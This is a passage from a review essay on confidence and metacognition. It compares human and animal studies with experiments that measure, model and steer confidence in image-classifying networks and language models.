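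The conclusion depends on the two bell curves having the same width. Suppose the evidence averages 0 for all strings, but its standard deviation is 2 for strings that obey the rules and 1 for strings that break them. An observer who answers "obeys" above 0 is right half the time. If she reports high confidence only above 1.5, she is right on 77% of high-confidence trials and 45% of the rest, although she uses one signal and fixed thresholds. Even if unequal widths don't explain the result, extra information about the strings could make her confidence more accurate without any process that represents her decision. Blind insight therefore doesn't establish claim 3. The task also tests learned rules, and the same pattern has yet to be shown in perception.

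Brain imaging gives a more direct hint of a later stage in blindsight. *A little history goes a long way* cites studies of a single patient whose prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious sight than during blindsight. This fits claim 3 if the extra activity evaluates the first decision. But the patient also reported seeing in only one condition, so the activity could instead reflect the experience or the report. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare trials with the same report and equal accuracy but different confidence.

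## Running the same designs on image-classifying networks

A researcher can read every internal signal in an artificial neural network, damage a hundred copies in exactly the same way and choose everything the network learns from, none of which is possible with a patient such as GY. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the previous layer's activity by a set of weights and adds up the results. Training changes the weights until the network's answers are mostly right.

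Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, were the first to run nearly all the designs described so far, apart from shifting attention, on one kind of network. A stack of layers called the encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers. Two output layers then read the same list:

choice = g₁(encoder(image))

confidence = g₂(encoder(image))

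The researchers trained the choice output to name the handwritten digit or everyday object in the picture. They trained the confidence output to give 1 when the network's answer was right and 0 when it was wrong, so it learned to estimate the probability of being correct. Both kinds of training also adjusted the encoder. During training, the researchers independently varied the contrast of the images and the amount of random noise on them.

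The researchers trained other networks by trial and error to judge whether a grating tilted left or right. These networks earned a reward for each correct answer and could opt out, much like the monkeys in the microstimulation experiment. Training did not specify how confident the networks should be, so the researchers measured confidence by how rarely the networks opted out.

### More confidence at the same accuracy

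Webb and colleagues first varied the overall strength of the images. They doubled the noise on the digits and searched 500 contrast levels for the one that kept accuracy the same, which was also double the original (0.54, up from 0.27). The networks picked the right digit out of ten about 55% of the time in both conditions, but they were more confident on the strong images, those with higher contrast and noise. The networks trained on objects showed the same effect, and the networks trained on gratings opted out less often on strong images.

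The effect also appeared when two digits were superimposed, like the gratings in Koizumi's experiment. Networks trained to tell the two digits apart were about as accurate when the contrasts were 1 and 0.7 as when they were 0.5 and 0.27, but they were more confident at the higher contrasts. They also reproduced the crossover in which meta-d' rises for one answer and falls for the other as d' increases.

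The researchers trained 100 copies for each test, enough to detect almost any difference, so the size of these effects is more informative than their tiny p-values. For single digits, confidence was 0.05 higher for the strong images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changing what the networks learn from

That gap depended heavily on the training images. Webb and colleagues trained new networks on digits with different mixtures of contrast and noise, then gave them all the same test.

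| Training images | Confidence for strong images compared with weak ones |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise both vary | 0.05 higher |
| Only contrast varies | 0.27 higher |
| Only noise varies | lower |
| Noise is always 3.75 times the contrast | no reliable difference |

When only contrast varies during training, high-contrast images are easier, so higher confidence in them is usually justified. When only noise varies, noisier images are harder, and the network does best to lower its confidence. The test pairs high contrast with high noise, so each network applies what it learned to images where it no longer holds. When noise always rises with contrast during training, neither is a useful guide to difficulty, and the bias disappears.

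This is strong evidence that the bias can be rational, because changing the networks' experience changed the bias as predicted. Each kind of training also generally produced the highest meta-d' on images like those it used. Researchers can't restrict a person's lifetime of visual experience to scenes where only noise varies, but feedback experiments offer a weaker parallel. Webb and colleagues point out that people's crossover in meta-d' largely disappeared when Maniscalco's team gave them feedback on how well their confidence ratings worked.

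To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers trained another kind of network to compress each image into two numbers. When the images were plotted using these numbers, those of each digit formed a stretched cloud, with about 2.4 times as much variance along its length as across it. This resembles the unequal variance that Miyoshi and Lau, who both worked on the study, had assumed in their earlier account. An ideal observer model given the shape of these clouds showed the same biases as the networks.

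The team then compared this ideal observer with simpler rules on 10,000 combinations of contrast for two overlaid digits. The ideal observer explained 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence, and no model could have explained more than 90%. The positive-evidence rule explained 82% and the balance-of-evidence rule 42%. Testing only the two simple rules would have suggested that the networks ignore evidence against their choice. One weakness of the comparison is that the two-number map came from a separate network, and the classifiers may not organise their evidence in the same way.

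### Simulated brain stimulation

In Webb's networks, unlike in people, all the noise is in the image, so the same image always produces the same confidence. These results therefore don't show that a network's confidence depends on its internal state rather than on the image alone. To separate the two, a researcher has to change the network's internal state while keeping the image the same, as brain stimulation studies do in people.

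Webb and colleagues imitated TMS by adding random noise to the activity of one layer. In the first layer, which stood in for the visual cortex, the noise lowered d' and raised confidence, as weak pulses to the visual cortex had done in Rahnev's six participants. In the last layer before the outputs, it lowered meta-d' more than d'. Webb's group compared this with the effect that Rounis reported for the prefrontal cortex, but Bor's group could not replicate that effect, so the match gives the model little support.

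The first-layer result supports claim 1, although the wiring guarantees most of it. The confidence output receives only what the encoder passes on, so disturbing the encoder was bound to affect confidence in some way. The direction of the change is more interesting, because a process that tracked the reliability of the network's evidence would have lowered confidence as that evidence became less reliable. Training with varying noise could teach the networks to discount noise in an image, but their training never included noise that arose inside the network.

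### Simulated blindsight

Webb and colleagues imitated damage to the primary visual cortex by multiplying the activity of the first layer by 0.01. The remaining 1% represented the signals that reach later areas by other routes and may explain what patients can still do. They used networks trained on noisier images than before and tested them at five levels of contrast.

The damaged networks still told the two digits apart well, but their confidence was low and their meta-d' was close to zero. In undamaged networks, meta-d' was about equal to d'. The researchers set new confidence criteria from the damaged networks' own outputs, so criteria carried over from the undamaged networks can't explain the low meta-d'. Confidence had almost the same distribution after right answers as after wrong ones, so no criterion could have separated them well.

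Webb and colleagues say the choices survive the damage because some signal remains, but they don't work out why confidence suffers so much more. The choices probably survive because the damage shrinks signal and noise equally. The networks add no noise afterwards, so activity reduced to 1% of its strength can carry almost as much information as before. A brain does add noise at later stages, which might obscure a signal that weak.

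The loss of informative confidence may come from the way units respond. In these networks, a unit's output is a line with one bend, steep on one side and nearly flat on the other. If activity varies only slightly, few units cross their bend, and the network's output is almost a linear function of its input. If x is the evidence for one digit over the other, the choice depends only on whether x is positive or negative, so a linear function can make it. But confidence has to rise in both directions, like |x|, which a linear function can't do. If this explanation is right, the damaged networks' confidence should rise with evidence for one digit and fall with evidence for the other. Measuring confidence separately for the two answers would test this.

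The damaged networks only partly resemble patients. As in the networks, GY's bets were less informative in his blind field than in his seeing field, but he bet high about as often in both fields. The networks also had no chance to adapt to the damage, whereas GY had years. Retraining only the later layers after the damage would make the comparison fairer and show whether informative confidence returns.

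### One variable behind choice and confidence

The networks now showed most of the dissociations that researchers had used to argue that the brain computes choice and confidence differently. Webb and colleagues could look inside the networks to see whether they computed the two differently.

In networks that told two digits apart, two independent patterns accounted for over 97% of the variation in the activity of the 100 units in the penultimate layer. The strength of the first pattern, x, predicted the choice output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 would be perfect). The strength of the second predicted the confidence output (R² = 0.90), but it was close to |x|, the size of x without its sign (R² = 0.86). The network therefore had a single variable rather than separate signals for choice and confidence, and its confidence mostly reflected how far that variable was from the boundary between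 the two answers.

Two signals can look unrelated even when one is computed from the other. For example, if x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the correlation between x and |x| is zero. Single units in the networks trained on gratings showed the same pattern. One unit predicted opting out very well (R² = 0.87) but the choice poorly (0.16), while another predicted the choice well (0.83) but had almost no relation to opting out (0.004). A neuroscientist who recorded similar cells in a monkey might well call them confidence neurons and infer a separate system.

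This arrangement may also explain why noise in the penultimate layer lowered meta-d' more than d'. Random noise disturbs x and the copy of |x| separately, so when it causes a wrong choice, the confidence signal does not reflect the error.

Webb and colleagues also repeated the analysis that Peters and Thesen's team had run on epilepsy patients, in which evidence against the choice helped to predict the choice but not confidence. A classifier trained on all 11,236 units of a network gave the same pattern. When they trained it on only the penultimate layer, evidence against the choice improved predictions of both choice and confidence. They suspect that training on so many units had led to an imperfect solution. The patients' recordings pooled activity from much of the cortex, so the original analysis could have missed a variable shared by choice and confidence in the same way. This weakens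 one of the more direct pieces of evidence for claim 2.

It also weakens any inference from these dissociations to claim 3. When the researchers used the absolute value of the choice output as confidence, it showed the same biases as the trained confidence output, although they had not trained the choice output to evaluate anything. The biases can therefore arise without a separate process that assesses the decision, in a network or in a person.

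### Whether the confidence output monitors the network

The confidence output can still reasonably be described as monitoring the network's decisions. Its training target depends on the network's answer as well as the image. For a blurry 7, the target is 1 if the network classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't, so two networks with different weaknesses would have to learn different confidence outputs. Each output would estimate how likely its own network is to be right, which is close to the wording of claim 3. On this reading, the shared variable is not an objection, because a monitor should use the evidence behind the decision it monitors.

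But the confidence output never receives the network's answer. It applies a fixed formula to the same list of numbers that the choice output uses. To do well in training, it only has to learn which images this network tends to get wrong, and it can do that from visible features such as contrast. The bias changed with the training images, which suggests that the confidence output relies heavily on such features. When the researchers degraded the network's own signals, confidence rose. The confidence output had learned something about the network's reliability during training, but it did not detect that the network had since become less reliable.

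Whether that is enough for claim 3 depends on what "represents" means. The penultimate layer contains the strength of the evidence behind the choice, and the confidence output turns it into a probability of being right. If claim 3 requires only this, the researchers made it true when they chose the training target, and the dissociations added no evidence for it. If it requires a process that detects when the network's own processing goes wrong, the simulated TMS results count against it.

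### Networks with no confidence output

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, removed the confidence output. They used a small four-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, which were already trained to recognise objects in photographs. They trained 25 copies of each network on each of three tasks: judging the average tilt of eight gratings, which of two overlaid gratings had the higher contrast, and the tilt of a single noisy grating.

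Each network ended in a single unit with an output a between 0 and 1. An output of 0.5 or more meant one answer, and a lower output meant the other. Confidence was a or 1 − a, whichever was larger. Confidence computed this way cannot follow the positive-evidence rule, which ignores evidence for the unchosen answer, because a already combines the evidence for both answers.

The researchers set three levels of overall strength for each task and adjusted the images until accuracy was about 70% at every level. Confidence rose with strength in all three kinds of network and all three tasks. Variance neglect was directly visible in the evidence reaching the output unit, where strong images moved the averages for the two answers further apart and also made the evidence more variable. Raising contrast alone mainly separated the averages, while raising the noise or the evidence for the wrong answer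 mainly increased the spread.

The networks were also badly overconfident, usually averaging above 90% confidence at 70% accuracy. To correct this, Shekhar and Rahnev used temperature scaling, which divides the evidence on every trial by the same number T before converting it into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z| / T))

Here z is the evidence reaching the output unit. In the four-layer networks, average confidence fell from 97% to 74%, but the difference between strong and weak images remained.

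To see why the difference remains, suppose z averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 2 for weak images, and ±2 with a standard deviation of 4 for strong ones. Accuracy is 69% for both.

| | Weak images | Strong images |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, T = 1 | 80% | 88% |
| Average confidence, T = 4 | 61% | 69% |

Dividing by 4 makes the network's confidence match its accuracy for strong images, but it doesn't remove the gap. To do that, T would have to be twice as large for strong images, which would require first identifying which kind of image it was.

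The crossover in meta-d' was less consistent. Each kind of network produced it in only two of the three tasks, and not always the same two. Shekhar and Rahnev don't know why, and suggest that the crossover may depend partly on other processes. The networks still show that it can arise without a special confidence rule.

The networks did not behave like people in a fourth task, which used coloured patches as in Boldt's experiment. Stronger and more variable colours had made people less confident, but they made all three kinds of network more confident. Wider evidence distributions are therefore enough to explain the usual effect, but not its reversal with colours. People may give less weight to extreme patches, and Shekhar and Rahnev have yet to test networks that do the same.

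Shekhar and Rahnev's explanation, based on wider evidence, fits well with Webb's, based on learned statistics. Shekhar and Rahnev trained their networks on wide ranges of contrast and noise, which resembles Webb's standard training. Webb's networks lost the bias when noise always rose with contrast, so a stronger image does not automatically mean higher confidence. Training seems to determine whether a network compensates for overall strength. If the network doesn't compensate, strong images produce larger outputs, which a fixed formula turns into higher confidence.

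### The number of possible digits

The many-hypotheses account instead predicts that the bias should grow with the number of possibilities a network has to distinguish. In *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, Kozyra and colleagues retrained Webb's networks on between two and ten kinds of digit and matched accuracy at 55%. The confidence gap between strong and weak images grew with the number of digits (p = 0.005) and levelled off at higher numbers, as the account predicts. The growth depended mainly on how many digits the output layers handled, rather than how many the encoder was trained on. This fits the idea that competition between possible answers causes the bias.

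Fixing accuracy at 55% makes this result harder to interpret, because 55% is far above chance with ten digits (10%) but barely above it with two (50%). The images in the two-digit condition must therefore have been extremely faint, which may have limited the size of any confidence gap. The result also held when the networks had reached different levels of accuracy in training, but matching the conditions by their distance from chance would be a better check.

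Competition between many answers can't be the only cause of the bias, because Shekhar and Rahnev's networks showed it clearly with only two answers and one output unit. In networks, having more answers seems to strengthen a bias that the training images can produce even with two.

Kozyra and colleagues also point out that Webb's account does not easily explain why the bias reverses immediately when people look for the weaker of two options. A network whose bias comes from its training images would presumably need retraining before the bias reversed.

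### Testing human confidence rules inside a network

Researchers have also used networks as a stand-in for human vision, to supply the internal evidence that they can't record in people. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a network called RTNet. Each time RTNet processes an image, it draws a new random set of weights and so produces slightly different evidence. It adds up this evidence separately for each possible answer until one total reaches a threshold. Unlike Webb's networks, it can therefore give different answers to the same image.

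Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers showed RTNet the same kind of images, matched its accuracy to the human average, and applied seven confidence rules to its final evidence. For each person and each rule, they fitted only the three cutoffs that divide confidence into four ratings. The table shows how much worse the other six rules did than the best one, by the Akaike information criterion.

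| Rule for confidence | Average gap to the best rule |
|---|---|
| Difference in evidence between the top two digits | 0 |
| Probability of the chosen digit minus the average of the others | 12 |
| Difference in probability between the top two digits | 16 |
| Entropy (how evenly probability is spread over all eight) | 22 |
| Positive-evidence rule | 59 |
| Softmax of the evidence | 70 |
| Probability of the chosen digit | 81 |

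The positive-evidence rule did badly again, this time with complex images and eight possible answers. It had seemed most attractive for such tasks because it avoids weighing every alternative. The softmax did even worse, although it is the standard way to compute a network's confidence and is also the formula in the many-hypotheses account. Shekhar and colleagues still recommend the softmax for predicting a network's errors rather than imitating a person, because it uses all the available evidence.

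The lead over the runner-up was the winning rule in the digit task, but it predicted the wrong order of confidence for some displays of coloured dots. The dot displays were better for distinguishing the rules, because the experimenters could set the strength of every colour. In the digit task, the strength of the runner-up depended on which digits looked alike.

RTNet also differs from people in ways that matter for the fits. Its responses vary less when an image is repeated. All seven rules predicted that confidence would rise when people aimed for accuracy instead of speed, but people's ratings hardly changed (3.31 and 3.33). The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which also had little effect on accuracy. They chose the confidence rules and tuned the criteria to people's ratings, so the study tests theories about people and doesn't show how RTNet, or any other network, would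 represent its own confidence.

### A human pattern that the networks lack

*Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (Xue, Fung and Rahnev, 2026) examines confidence after errors. The researchers made gratings easier to judge either by raising the contrast or by tilting the grating further from the 45-degree boundary between the two answers. They tested 55 people and 30 copies of a four-layer network, whose confidence was the size of the activity in its one output unit. The table gives the average change in confidence for each step towards an easier grating.

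| Change to the grating | Answers | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher contrast | correct | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| Higher contrast | wrong | +0.15 | −0.04 |
| Larger tilt | correct | +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Larger tilt | wrong | −0.05 | −0.10 |

People and networks have different confidence scales, so only the signs of the effects are comparable. The signs differ in one row, where higher contrast made people more confident in their wrong answers but made 29 of the 30 networks less confident in theirs. As with people, contrast in the same data affected the networks' confidence more than tilt did, but affected their accuracy less. People and networks can therefore agree on average confidence even when their confidence arises differently.

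Xue and colleagues conclude that people use something that standard networks lack. Their leading candidate is a visibility signal, which raises confidence when the image is clear, whatever the answer. This would also explain an exception, an earlier experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which higher contrast lowered people's confidence in their errors. The noise around the gratings kept the overall contrast of the display constant, so people had no easy cue to its quality. The evidence is mixed. When Xue and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people were told how difficult each trial would be, confidence in errors no longer fell on easier trials, but it didn't clearly rise either.

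The difference might also come from noise. To bring the networks down to human accuracy, the researchers had to use tilts about twenty times smaller than those they showed people. People's errors on such clear gratings must come largely from internal noise, while a network of this kind has none and errs only because of the image. If higher contrast also increased people's internal noise, their confidence on errors could rise without any visibility signal. Adding noise to the networks' layers, as in the simulated TMS, would test this.

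The networks also had no output trained to predict whether their answers were correct. Webb's confidence output learned to treat high contrast as a sign that an answer was probably right, much as a visibility signal does. Testing a network with such an output on the same gratings would show whether that training is enough to make it more confident in its errors at higher contrast.

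## Measuring and perturbing confidence in language models

Webb's image classifiers had a single confidence output, and its training target determined what the output meant. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and has no such output. Researchers instead use at least four different measures of its confidence, which can give different results for the same answer.

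### Four things called confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. For a multiple-choice question, the network produces a number for each option, called a logit, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", or let it abstain. Or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the answer is right.

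| Measure | Closest equivalent in people or animals |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | the internal evidence itself, which researchers can only infer |
| Stated confidence | a confidence rating |
| Probe | a classifier trained on brain recordings |
| Abstention | an opt-out choice |

Stated confidence is the measure most like a human rating. The model gives it after answering, on a scale, and it depends on the criteria for each point on that scale. It also has the same weaknesses as a human rating. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on scenes in simulated fog. In the thickest fog, one small model identified objects with 22% accuracy, but its average stated confidence was 90%, 73% or 96%, depending on how the researchers worded the confidence question. This fits the definition of a confidence-accuracy dissociation,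 but it may only reflect a shift in the criteria for the ratings.

Answer probability has a different weakness for open-ended questions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose sampled answers to an opinion question all take the same stance in different words. Each wording has a low probability even though the stance is consistent. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem.

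### Answer probability as internal evidence

With two options, A and B, the model's choice depends on the sign of the logit difference, and the probability of the chosen answer depends on its size:

LD = logit of A − logit of B

Temperature scaling converts |LD| into a probability, as it did for the image classifiers. LD therefore gives both choice and confidence, as a single number does in a first-order model. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LD behaves like the internal evidence in signal detection theory. Four models that accept images, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 3, made simple visual judgements, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast.

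These models always produce the same logits for the same image, so the researchers made many images at each difficulty level, varying irrelevant details such as the exact noise pattern. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger |LD| were more often correct. As the images got easier, |LD| rose for correct answers and fell for errors, except that for Gemma 3 it stayed flat on errors in the contrast task. Qwen and Gemma 3 showed the same pattern when they chose which of two cities had more people.

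These results are consistent with a single signal underlying both choice and confidence. They don't establish claim 1, because all the variation came from the images or questions, as in Webb's networks. They also show no dissociation, because accuracy and confidence changed together.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that their tasks changed the strength and reliability of the evidence together. They therefore can't tell whether LD is adjusted for noise or shows variance neglect. If it shows variance neglect, a given |LD| would mean lower accuracy for noisier images.

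Manipulating overall evidence strength would help answer this question, but a search found no direct test on language or vision-language models that matched accuracy. The closest is the fog experiment, in which accuracy fell to chance as the fog thickened, while three models' internal and stated confidence stayed high. But fog only weakens the signal, and the experiment did not match accuracy.

### Which formula fits confidence over several options

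The common formulas for confidence all rank answers in the same order when there are two options, but can rank them differently when there are more. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) defines several of these formulas, and the table applies four of them to two invented questions.

| Formula | Logits 2, 1, −5, −5 | Logits 2, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the runner-up in logits | 1 | 1 |
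| Probability of the chosen answer | 73% | 48% |
| Lead over the runner-up in probability | 46 points | 30 points |
| Entropy (higher means less certain) | 0.59 | 1.27 |

Shekhar and colleagues found that, when people identified digits, the formula that best fitted their confidence was the lead in evidence over the runner-up. A search found no study that fits these formulas to a language model's stated confidence in the same way, so which one fits best is unknown. Kumaran's visual tasks can't show this because they had only two options.

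If the logits are the evidence, answer probability can't follow the positive-evidence rule, because adding 5 to every logit raises the chosen answer's logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Stated confidence could still follow the rule, because the model might compute its rating from earlier activity.

### Where a model stores its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models compute the confidence ratings they give, mainly by studying Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending with a colon. A language model's activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the request cannot affect activity at the line break. If that activity already determines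 the rating, the model must have computed its confidence without being asked.

The researchers tested this with steering. They averaged the network's activity separately for high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted the difference between the averages on new trials. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

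In a further experiment, copying the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the text was unchanged. Swaps between equally confident questions caused less change. The activity at the line break therefore holds information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between selected tokens. In a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking its attention to the question or answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control condition. With the original prompt, which had over a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking the direct route had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared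 in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

Steering at the line break dissociates confidence from accuracy and answer probabilities, changing only confidence. Accuracy couldn't have changed, because the answer is already in the text and later activity can't alter it. The result is informative because it shows that confidence depends on activity at this position, before the request appears.

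Kumaran and colleagues also argue that stated confidence is second-order. Steering the activity that produces the first token of the answer did not change the later confidence rating. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%.

The steering result is good evidence for claim 2, because it suggests that the rating isn't simply a readout of the signal that produced the answer. The comparison of percentages is weaker evidence, because token probabilities on open questions like these also reflect word choice, and a probe that uses thousands of internal values has an obvious advantage over six summary measures.

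Whether this supports claim 3 depends on whose answer the model is evaluating. The ratings did separate right from wrong answers, with a 71% chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. But the researchers supplied the answer as text, and they note that the network's activity is then the same as when it writes the answer itself. The same process could presumably rate an answer someone else had written, as Fleming and Daw's bystander does.

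Stated confidence may also be insensitive to how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that a vision-language model had written before its rating. In roughly two-thirds of cases or more, the distribution of its ratings for the visual part of the task barely changed. Training meant to improve calibration made the ratings slightly less sensitive. If a model monitored its own reasoning, its confidence should change when that reasoning gets worse, but not necessarily when the reasoning is replaced with a different, equally sound argument.

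### Changing internal confidence to change abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining, it abstained on 56.6% of the same questions. Its answer probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it abstained on far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was about 77%.

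Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers controlled for answer probability. However, it was worse than answer probability at separating right from wrong answers.

These are correlations, so the researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the model got 59.2% of the questions it answered right. The strongest steering towards high confidence lowered abstention to 7.0%, with 53.7% accuracy on the questions it answered.

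This is a large causal effect but not a clean dissociation, because steering also changed the probabilities of the answer options, and accuracy on answered questions fell. Some of that fall is expected, since a model that seldom abstains has to answer harder questions. Testing whether steering changed the answers themselves would require comparing the model's choices on the same questions with and without steering, with no option to abstain.

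How the researchers built the steering direction also makes the result harder to interpret. They contrasted questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were closer. Adding this direction might only make the model less likely to produce the "5" that meant abstaining, without changing the probability that its answer was right. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstention to the answers, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome it is meant to explain.

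Abstention also depends on a criterion. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. The fitted model was

threshold at which abstaining and answering are equally likely = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time even when the instructed threshold was far below its confidence. Changing the instructions changed abstention on the same questions, although the confidence the researchers had measured beforehand was fixed.

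The contrast task shows how strict such a criterion can be. Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen's original answers were right 92.2% of the time, yet it abstained on 87.7% of trials, and 91.2% of the answers it withheld were right. The answers it kept were 99.95% accurate. The order in which Qwen withheld answers was near-optimal, as the researchers say, but it withheld too many for a 60% threshold. A low rate of answering, like GY's cautious bets, is therefore poor evidence of low confidence.

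### Confidence and commitment

If stated confidence and abstention both depend on criteria, they might be more closely related to each other than either is to correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining in the prompt. A later prompt showed the model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

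Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted this later choice with how well it predicted correctness. The measure for correctness is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and the measure for the later choice is analogous. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. Answer probability predicted both about equally well.

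A gap like this is not surprising by itself. If the bell-curve observer with a d' of 1 withholds every answer for which her evidence is less than 1 from the criterion, her confidence predicts her decisions to withhold with a score of 1 but her correctness with a score of only 0.66. The gap appears even though she has a single signal and is trying to judge correctness, because her decisions follow that signal exactly, while her correctness also depends on noise she can't detect.

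Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median score 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). If the remainder had been extra evidence about the answer, it should have predicted correctness too.

This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something other than accurate information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the other component is a readiness to commit. For example, a familiar name in a question might make a model rate its answer too highly and then stand by it. The rating would still be a bad estimate of correctness, and Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can count as confidence.

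The comparison relates one set of ratings to two outcomes rather than comparing two conditions, so it is not a confidence-accuracy dissociation. A steering experiment in Gemma 4 31B comes closer to one. Probes trained on activity just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted later abstention with a score of 0.94 and correctness with a score of 0.66. Kumaran then built a steering direction from the activity on high-rated and low-rated answers, and removed the part it shared with answer probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway.

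This design improves on the earlier steering experiment because the direction came from trials without an option to abstain. The prompt already contained the answer during steering, so the answer's accuracy and original probability stayed fixed while abstention changed. If abstention measures confidence, this is a dissociation. But the experiment measured only abstention, so steering may have changed either the model's confidence or its criterion for answering.

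### Seeing the first answer

Researchers can erase a language model's memory of an answer it has just given by removing the answer from the text, whereas a person would usually remember it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to test how an earlier choice affects confidence. Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a town. A second prompt let it revise its choice, sometimes after advice from a fictitious second model. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

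The measure of confidence was the probability of the option the model had chosen first, whichever option it chose in the end. Seeing its first answer raised this probability by 0.21. Without advice, the model was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but overconfident by 0.21 when it was visible. Averaged over all advice conditions, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

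Simple copying can't fully explain this, because Gemma still processed the question in an easier task, where it judged which of two numbers was even. When shown a wrong answer as its own, it switched 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer.

This is a confidence-accuracy dissociation, because the option was equally likely to be correct whether or not the language model was shown that it had chosen it. But confidence here is measured by the answer probability, so showing the answer changed the model's internal evidence rather than dissociating confidence from it. Fleming and Daw's second-order model also treats a person's own choice as evidence, but it predicts lower confidence on average after choosing, whereas the language model's confidence rose.

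When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it would have changed an ideal observer's, while supporting advice had almost the ideal effect. Opposing advice led Gemma to change its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Advice gives the model new information, so the conditions without advice are better for isolating the effect of a choice.

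The boost may come from labelling an answer as the model's own rather than from the model having chosen it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each of a question's four options, with each option presented as either the model's answer or the user's. The four ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the confidence measure, they added up to roughly 198 to 315% for answers labelled as the model's and 135 to 243% for answers labelled as the user's.

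Both conditions covered the same options, so accuracy was the same, and the higher ratings for answers labeled as the model's own are a dissociation. They also count against claim 3. A process that monitored the model's real decisions should distinguish the option the model would have chosen from the three others that were only labeled as its answer, but the high totals suggest that the label raised confidence much more widely.

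### Signal detection measures

Signal detection measures transfer most easily to tasks with two possible answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three such tasks, including judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The models gave their answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model did 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task, so the estimates are far more precise than in most human experiments.

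Meta-d' was between about 65% and 90% of d', so the ratings lost some of the information available for the choice. A first-order model with extra noise predicts this loss. The result doesn't show that the ratings reflect the language model's own state, because the sentences varied in difficulty, which inflates meta-d', as in Rahnev and Fleming's staircase data. A language model could score fairly well just by recognising which sentences are usually hard to classify.

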